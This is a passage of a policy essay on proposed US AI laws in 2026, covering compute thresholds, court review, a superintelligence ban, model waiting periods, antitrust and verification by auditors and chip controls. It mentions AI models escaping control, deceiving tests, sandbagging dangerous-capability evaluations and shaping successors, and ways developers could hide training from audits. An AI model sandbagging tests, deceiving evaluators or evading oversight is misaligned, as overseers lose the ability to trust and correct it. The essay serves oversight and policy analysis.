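Anthropic's compute count seems to match the bill's on the most important point, since both include reinforcement learning and other later training. The two counts could still differ when a developer makes a model by continuing to train an older one. The bill would include the compute used to train the older model, but Anthropic's figure might not, since 机器之心 describes it as the compute for a single training run. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably do continue pretraining older models. If so, some Claude models could be under 10^26 by Anthropic's count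 and over it by the bill's.

Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold, that Opus 5.5 probably does too, and that several earlier Opus models don't. If those guesses are right, section 8 would cover Anthropic's strongest models today but miss some that were near the frontier a few months earlier.

The gap is likely to grow. Vladimir_Nesov also supposes that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods can match it with roughly a third of the compute. An equally capable model would then need about 10^26 operations, and the bill covers only models that used more. These are an outsider's estimates, but any steady improvement in training methods would eventually have the same effect.

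The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to pick the level that best captures the dangerous models and leaves out the rest, taking into account how much more efficient algorithms and hardware have become. More efficient algorithms are usually a reason for a lower threshold, so the Under Secretary could conclude that the threshold was too high and have no power to change it.

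The drafters were presumably worried about covering too many companies, which was a reasonable concern when developers improved models mainly by using more compute. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A law with a fixed threshold would have covered more models each year, including many well behind the frontier. Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite problem, that a law could cover too few.

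The exclusive-means clause also applies only to frontier models, so the threshold oddly leaves smaller models less protected. Officials could not use section 8 to stop a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but the exclusive-means clause wouldn't limit their other powers. Anthropic's largest models would have the protection of a hearing, while its smaller ones could face the same kind of improvised halt as in June. The clause on derived models would help a little, since it can cover a smaller model trained on a halted model's outputs, but the Secretary would first have to halt the larger one.

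Congress could let officials lower the threshold, or it could use a different measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory promise not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better training methods as well as extra compute, so a limit based on it would cover an efficient model that falls below the 10^26 compute threshold. But pretraining loss would not reflect a model's gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's article but wrote that loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to address.

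Emergency orders may not need a numerical threshold, because an official already has to find that a particular model is dangerous. Congress could keep the 10^26 threshold for the bill's routine reporting duties and let section 8 cover any model from a frontier developer that meets the catastrophic-risk test. This would give the Secretary more discretion, but the finding and the hearing would still protect harmless models. It would also remove developers' temptation to stop training just below the threshold.

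### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The draft's definition of danger is close to the FRONTIER Act's. The government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

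The main difference between Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act is who decides. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would already be halted when the case reached court, and the judge would mostly ask whether the Secretary had acted reasonably.

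Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

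Oversight of the evaluators is another weak point. They would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The department could not set standards for them later, so Congress would have to fix any problem with another law. Hashim did praise some parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

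Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it needed safeguards against abuse. He wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace hazards, and agreed that the standard for using the power shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used it.

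Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that a dangerous model should be taken down before the parties argue about it. An AI disaster may be impossible to undo, whereas most workplace hazards injure a limited number of people. Even under the workplace law that Cimino cited, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer.

Courts can act quickly, as the overnight order to reopen the West Coast ports in 2002 showed. But judges in strike cases rarely questioned the government's evidence, whereas Anthropic's draft would require them to decide everything afresh. The government's evidence might also come largely from an evaluator that the developer had hired. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights the next morning, the department could lose because it hadn't had time to prove its case. Letting a judge order a halt of a few days on a lower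 standard of proof, before the full hearing, would solve much of this problem.

A government order halted two of Anthropic's models in June, so the company has an interest in a high bar for such orders. That experience is also a good reason to worry about abuse. Stanciuc reported that the draft would prohibit every other agency or official from suspending a model, though Cimino said it would leave export controls in place. If Cimino is right, the government could still repeat the June halt, which seems to have shaped the draft.

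Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive. Cimino said the company would revise the language on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Cimino also said the draft left out some of Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI development because the company was still working out whether they could become law.

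### The Sanders–Casar bill has no end date

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill, which did not yet have a number, on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it describes as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until the government created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and that department issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

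Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He added that the bill would not pause all AI and that the technology could bring medical breakthroughs.

This is a stronger argument for a halt than the FRONTIER Act's sponsors make, and it avoids one problem with emergency orders. Officials wouldn't have to recognize the dangerous model in time, because Congress would already have stopped all advanced development.

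The pause would have no fixed end, however, and developers could do nothing to end it. The government would have to create a department, staff it, appoint a scientific board and write the rules. The FRONTIER Act would give an existing department 180 days just to write three sets of rules. The pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted more than three years while officials wrote a policy. An AI pause on the same terms could easily last longer than a year, even if everyone involved wanted it to end.

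People who supported the pause for its own sake would have a reason to keep the department from finishing the rules. But the pause would end when the department issued rules, whether or not they were any good, so an administration that disliked the law could issue weak ones quickly and let development resume. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A deadline would help prevent delay, and minimum requirements in the statute would help prevent weak rules.

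Current models may already have some of the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that the ban covers. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests reportedly found more deception than in earlier models, which suggests that those models showed some too. Depending on how the department measured deception, the ban could apply to products that millions of people use.

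Support was limited even among people worried about the risks. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

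### Free-speech challenges

A developer could also challenge any of these halts under the First Amendment, because models produce text, people use them to get information, and some developers publish the weights. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterward.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2001 the Second Circuit also accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that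 unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

On that reasoning, the government could probably stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks. It would have more trouble halting one for explaining how to make a pathogen, because the danger is the information itself. The stage of development also matters, since publishing weights looks much like speech, while a training run or automated research inside a company looks more like ordinary business activity.

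Courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

At least once, a judge has stopped a publication to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A halt on releasing one model's weights would likewise lose its purpose if another developer published an equally dangerous model.

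The FRONTIER Act's procedure may be more vulnerable than its definition of danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law that let a board ban a film and left the exhibitor to challenge the ban in court. The Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge. If courts treated the release of a model as speech, a 45-day halt without ordinary judicial review would be hard to defend. The bill preserves constitutional claims only against section 8 itself or the Secretary's structure and authority, so a claim that a particular order suppressed speech might not qualify.

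Anthropic's draft would do much better under *Freedman*, because the government would have to go to a judge before blocking anything. The Sanders–Casar bill would be the most exposed, since developers would need approval before releasing a model and the initial pause has no set end. Congress could reduce the risk in the FRONTIER Act by requiring a judge to rule within days on any order that stops a release. It could keep the slower administrative procedure for orders on training and internal use, where the free-speech claim is weaker.

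## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

The bills before Congress in the fall of 2026 would stop either a single dangerous model or nearly all advanced development. Some people in the industry wanted a narrower rule that would let a developer finish a new model, test it and perhaps sell it, but require a fixed wait before using it in research on its successors. The wait would start automatically, as it does for mergers. Anthropic began a trial of the idea about four months after a forecasting group described it in a blog post.

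### The staff letter and the nine-month rule

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by AI employees, drew more than 1,300 signatures from people at every frontier AI company in the US, according to Noahpinion. The signatories wanted an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts.

Lifland's group spent most of a week working out what the tools could be and published four options in August in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

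The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap, partly because companies could use the time to stockpile training data.

A longer-lasting option would divide up companies' computing power. They might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work while its competitors got the benefit.

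The forerunner of the waiting period is a minimum age for models used in AI research. Companies could use a model in this research only after some months, "perhaps 9 months", had passed since they finished training it.

The last option is to limit the risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might require each company to keep that chance below about 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the combined chance of a takeover would be about 42%. The group concedes that its threshold is enormously high, but in its example an unrestrained race carries a 75% risk. It considers a risk limit the ideal system if the assessments are done well. It also warns that the estimates would be subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

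The group suggested starting with the simplest option and working toward the harder ones, while choosing between the division of computing power and the minimum age. It thought aggressive limits would clearly be worthwhile once AI could fully automate software engineering, but its members disagreed about whether to impose them sooner.

The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from the nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. One argument for the rule is that it delays when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims. Another is that the public would usually get a new model before the company's researchers did, the reverse of what often happens now, so outsiders could find its faults while the company was still building with an older one.

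The group's cleverest argument is that the rule slows development most when a slowdown is most useful, which is when new models are making research much faster. If the people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development very much are right, researchers lose little by working with an older model.

### From "pacing" to a number of days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei took up the employees' word and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

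The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

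Other executives backed the plan within hours. A newsletter post about the essays names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Jensen Huang of NVIDIA dissented. Agreeing was fairly easy at that stage because nobody had committed to a particular delay. Two months later, the policy writer Anton Leicht complained that "no one knows what that means" and that supporters and opponents were arguing about different things (Leicht, 2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*).

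Amodei specified the number of days in his second essay, on November 30. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the essay's five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period, which would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

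Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. The comparison explains why Amodei chose a delay over a ban. The delay is meant to prevent the extreme form of recursive self-improvement while still allowing the routine help that models have given researchers for years.

Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and may lengthen it. Only weeks earlier, the company had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

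### What a developer may do while it waits

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until January 18, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. A law with a 60-day wait would extend that restriction to March 5, and a 90-day wait would extend it to April 4. The nine-month rule would keep the model out of AI research until October 4.

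During the wait, Anthropic's researchers couldn't ask the new model to invent a training method, write code to test one, or prepare data for the next pretraining run. They could still do this work themselves or with an older model.

Parekh notes that safety and security teams can use the new model from the first day. An alignment team could check whether it deceives people, and security staff could have it search the company's own systems for weaknesses. This exception is valuable, since Anthropic says its models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues it fixed this fall. The waiting period restricts only the model's use in building the next one, so it doesn't stop a company from selling the model or using it for ordinary office work. Anthropic's current pause on releases is separate from this waiting period.

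The two versions differ in whom they bind, which could matter a great deal. Anthropic's promise that "we will not apply that model" to such research binds only Anthropic. Under the law Amodei describes, a new model "cannot be used" to enhance future frontier models, apparently by anyone. If only the developer had to wait and it sold the model in the meantime, a rival could buy access and use it for research that the developer couldn't do. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) treat this as a choice between an internal lag and a "uniform" one that also covers outside users. (elifland is Lifland's name on the forum.) Legislators would face the same choice, and a uniform lag would require developers to know what their customers were working on.

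A waiting period would also have to deal with research that serves both safety and capabilities. A method for catching errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both easier to trust and better at mathematics. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them. It suggests allowing safety research only within the share of computing power whose results a company must publish. Companies would then have less reason to abuse the exception, though some safety teams might avoid working on their company's best methods because they would have to reveal them.

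The trigger also needs work. Amodei's law would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves open what the model should be compared with. If it is compared with the best model anywhere, only the leading company waits and its rivals can catch up. If it is compared with the developer's own previous model, companies further behind must wait too. Either way, a developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

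annawang has a partial answer in a design published in November. A whole family of models would come under the rule as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small steps would therefore add up. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

In that design, the wait starts when the developer sends an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. If the developer later changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. The wait would at first last 10 days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or a task goes on for a long time, take longer to find in more capable models. Developers could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang decided against pausing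 training too, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage.

annawang specifies more clearly than Amodei what should happen during the wait. annawang's rule sets a minimum period of safety testing, so the developer must use the time to test. Amodei presents the wait mainly as a way to slow development, and the other principles specify the work to be done. They would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it. Lifland quotes a further proposal that the government be able to block internal use if a model presents an unacceptable risk.

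Congress would need to link these pieces so that the wait couldn't end before the testers finished. The agency's power to extend the wait would help, but Congress should cap the extensions or require new findings for each one, to avoid repeating the SEC's 37 orders against Canadian Javelin.

### How much progress fits into the wait

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks were in software. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At the reported rate, that length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

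The length of task the best model can manage grows by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. In nine months it grows more than fivefold. If the best model could manage a 20-hour task at the start, the best model could manage a 29-hour task after 60 days and a task of about 113 hours after nine months.

These percentages show roughly how fast the field moves during a wait, but not how much a wait would slow it down. Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the 60 days, so the delay depends on how much less that model helps them than the new one would.

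A simple model can illustrate this. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the wait lasts L days. In those L days, researchers using the old model do the work that would have taken L/s days with the new one. They have lost the difference:

delay per generation = L − L/s = L(1 − 1/s)

Suppose a successor would take 120 days to build with the new model's help, and the new model doubles the speed of research, so s is 2. During a 90-day wait, the researchers finish work that would take 45 days with the model's help. They then need another 75 days, so the successor is ready after 165 days, 45 days late. A 14-day wait would delay the successor by 7 days.

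| Wait | Growth in task length | Delay if s = 1.2 | Delay if s = 2 | Delay if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 2 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 46% | 10 days | 30 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 77% | 15 days | 45 days | 72 days |

The formula holds only if researchers using the old model wouldn't finish the successor before the wait ended. With a nine-month wait, they might. In the example, they would finish it with the old model in 240 days, or about eight months, so any wait longer than that would delay the successor by the same 120 days.

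The table also supports the AI Futures Project's point about skeptics. If s is barely above 1, a company loses very little research time even with a 90-day wait.

Nobody knows the right value of s. METR's finding of a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is a reason to try s = 2. But that figure seems to compare research with AI's help to research without it. A company in a waiting period could still use its previous model, so s could be well below 2.

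METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra computing power that a company would give to more productive researchers. In the paper's formula, progress depends on research labor to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. A new model that doubled the labor without adding any chips would therefore speed up progress by only 46%. A 90-day wait would then set the company back about 28 days instead of 45.

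The simple model also leaves out several factors that would make the delay shorter than the formula gives. Some developers would test a new model for a week or two before using it anyway, so that part of the wait would not delay them. Researchers can save up experiments for the day the wait ends, or keep improving the old model in the meantime. On the other hand, s may rise as models take over more of the research, and each wait would then cause a longer delay than the last.

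### Weeks or months of delay

Two forecasts give the total delay over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first would be postponed by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

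The forecasts are similar partly because both use the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The figures still fit the simple model. At s = 2, a 60-day wait adds 30 days per generation, so the delay would reach 126 days after a little more than four generations.

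Gould and Bostock mainly object that the November proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei's September essay asked for. In the simple model, again with s = 2, a company would need to wait about six months in each of four generations to lose a year. That is twice the longest initial wait Amodei suggests, though the agency could in principle raise the wait to six months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) is much harsher about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, "less than three months". He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to about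 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

He deliberately favors Anthropic in his arithmetic by assuming that research makes no progress during each wait. At s = 2, the 84 days become 42, close to Gould and Bostock's 37. So he seems to be right that 14 days would do little to postpone dangerous AI.

Anthropic's partial reply, from Amodei, is that two weeks is a first small step and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately working on the next one. Two weeks of testing might also turn up a fault before the model had written much of its successor's code, a benefit Häggström's count of days doesn't include. Lifland, who wants far more, calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practicing. If the rule proved unworkable, for example because nobody could agree on which research counted, it would be better to learn that from an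 experiment than from a new federal law.

Häggström also criticizes Amodei for refusing to adopt a waiting period of 60 to 90 days alone, even though Amodei thinks that length is right. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on such a course. The Straits Times saw the gap between the two numbers as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands for new models.

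Some people who want a longer delay would rather limit computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

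That is about three times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. It would also be a far more expensive rule for the companies, so the comparison is a little unfair. elifland and romeo think the two approaches are about equally good, with caps perhaps slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, as new models become more useful for research. If only one can be passed, they would push for whichever is much easier to pass.

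### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. He also opposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can slow down together.

The suspicion is reasonable in general, since a large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small one, but it fits the waiting period less well. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a startup with a modest model wouldn't have to wait, and Anthropic would be among the first to lose the use of its best model. The November essay also takes two positions that a company trying to shelter itself wouldn't normally choose: that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't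 protect a company from being sued.

The charge would be stronger if the trigger compared each model with its developer's previous one. Every company near the frontier would then have to wait, including those trying to catch up, and the leader would find it easier to stay ahead.

Antitrust law helps explain why Anthropic is waiting 14 days alone instead of 60 days with OpenAI and Google. A court could treat a joint delay as a cartel, even one meant to protect the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court replied, in effect, that because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, the engineers couldn't defend their agreement by arguing that competition was harmful.

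A court might treat an agreement to wait 60 days before using a model in research more leniently than an agreement on prices, but competitors would still be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would only partly solve the problem, because customers who thought the delay had harmed them could still sue for triple damages. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives participants that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. An administration that shared Sacks's view would presumably not use it.

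That leaves companies to commit separately, as Alaga and Schuett suggested in 2023. If OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait of its own, either company could drop its wait the next day. Neither could count on the other, so both would have reason to keep their waits short. A statute would remove this problem, because companies that wait as required by law haven't made an agreement.

The prospects for a statute were poor in the fall of 2026. On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But Amodei points out that a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A legally binding wait goes much further and would need either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington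 was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI development were growing.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei's November essay gives three reasons for rejecting a full stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely wasn't possible.

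The critics disagree most about the third reason. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and calls even the high standards Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". Lifland wants a pause, with research resuming only if talks with China fail, and then as slowly as the competition allows. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever anyone else does, and to use the decision to raise the alarm.

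Leicht, who has no commercial stake that would explain this view, also thinks a pause would be a blunder, because development might resume later in worse circumstances. He prefers pacing because a government can speed development up when security is good and slow it down when institutions can't keep up. A waiting period suits that approach fairly well, since an agency can change the number of days without rewriting the rule.

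The two camps disagree mainly about whether the waiting period is enough. Lifland supports it and wants it to be longer. Even Häggström says he would normally be glad of three extra months, but he objects that Anthropic could simply stop. The case for a full halt depends largely on how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. A series of long waits might provide much of the time needed if a year or two of work on current models is enough, but a wait of 60 or 90 days would be far too short if it takes decades, as Yudkowsky guessed in 2023.

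## Whether a pause can be checked, and whether rivals gain from it

Somebody would usually notice a violation of the older laws. A strike has pickets, a completed merger changes who runs the company, and exchanges record every trade. But an AI developer could break a pause using the same chips and staff as the day before, and outsiders would see no difference. The older laws also applied to nearly everyone whose compliance mattered, but Congress can't order a Chinese laboratory to stop or recall model weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

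### Accounting for computing time

How easily an inspector could spot a violation depends largely on how much computing the violation requires. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and hides 5,000 of them. The hidden chips would need about 230 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so even a rough audit could protect a halt on very large training runs. Breaking a waiting period takes far less computing. A few researchers could have the new model design their next experiment, and that work would be hard to pick out from everything else the model does that day.

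An inspector would audit computing time by working out how much computing the developer's chips could have done in a month and asking the company to account for it job by job. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could check the answers with network taps, which record the traffic between machines. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange a lot of data, so a big undeclared run should stand out. Taps might also expose customers' private data, though the group thinks technical measures could reduce that problem.

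Reinforcement learning is easier to disguise, because a model attempting practice tasks looks a lot like one answering customers. A developer could have an outside company run the tasks as an ordinary customer, grade the results and send them back as training data. The group therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations. Inspectors would have to check contracts and training data as well as chips.

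### People inside the company

Embedded evaluators are independent outsiders who can see a company's internal models, logs, processes and messages. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes them as the most obvious way to check compliance. By reading a new model's logs, an evaluator could discover that a team had used it for forbidden research, which counting chips would not reveal.

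Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. Each agreement has a set scope, and OpenAI can ask the groups to delay publication.

Those terms may suit a voluntary safety review, but they would be a weak way to enforce a law. An evaluator who finds a violation on day 10 of a 60-day wait needs to be able to tell the regulator immediately without the company ending the evaluator's access in response, which a statute could guarantee.

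Six people also can't review everything a company's AI agents do. They will need AI models to search the logs, and the best model for the job may be the one under inspection. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in AI auditors, because a company can wipe an auditor's memory afterward to protect its secrets. The company and the regulator would still have to trust the auditor's findings.

Evaluators could also check the tests that trigger a halt. If a company had trained its model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators might reveal what the model can really do by training it further on similar tasks. They might also learn from the company's research records how it hid the ability.

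Whistleblowers are a cheaper check. The AI Futures Project thinks that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power, if the government imposed harsh penalties. That is plausible for a large diversion, since dozens of engineers would probably have to know about it, but less plausible for a small one or a mistake. When a configuration error let one of OpenAI's research models reach the internet in September, there was no secret plan for an employee to report. The method will also get weaker as AI agents take over more of the research and fewer people know what is being done.

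### Controls built into the chips

A government could rely on hardware instead of people. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent training runs above a set amount of computing. It would combine controls inside chips, a registry that tracks chips from factory to owner, checks on who rents computing power, and limits on exports and production.

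Offline licensing is the control closest to an actual pause button. A regulator would license each chip to perform a certain number of operations. The chip's built-in software would count them, and when the allowance ran out, the chip would shut down or slow drastically until its owner obtained another license. To begin a pause, the regulator would stop issuing licenses. The license could arrive on a physical device, so the system would work in a data center with no internet connection. Intel has used a similar method to switch on extra features in some of its processors.

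A count of operations doesn't show what the operations were for, though. Refusing new licenses would eventually shut down a company's service to its customers along with its training runs. A chip that still had most of its allowance when the pause began could also keep training for a while. More sophisticated hardware could tell the difference, but it is further off, as the paper's summary of earlier research suggests:

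| Control | What it would stop | What it would miss | Time to develop, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Chips running past their allowance | Altered software and forged licenses | Within a year |
| Limits on connections between chips | Training on one very large cluster | Training spread over many small clusters | Under a year |
| Tamper-proof caps on operations | A training run that exceeds the cap | A large run split into smaller ones | Several years |
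| Model locking | Release or theft of a model's weights | Internal use by the developer | 1–5 years |

The limits on connections were already becoming less effective when Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote. They cite Google DeepMind research showing that large-scale training could achieve similar results with about a hundredth of the communication between chips previously needed.

Tamper-proof caps would put each chip in a sealed box with a small supervising processor. The processor would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computing it took. An inspector could add up the receipts behind a finished model to get its total training compute without seeing the company's code. The same hardware could support model locking, which encrypts a model's weights so that they work only on approved chips. Locking would help with a halt on release but do almost nothing for a halt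 on internal use.

The paper sensibly proposes that regulators use broad tests of ability to keep the compute threshold up to date. They would lower it when a new model matched the previous best with less computing. The FRONTIER Act doesn't allow that kind of reduction.

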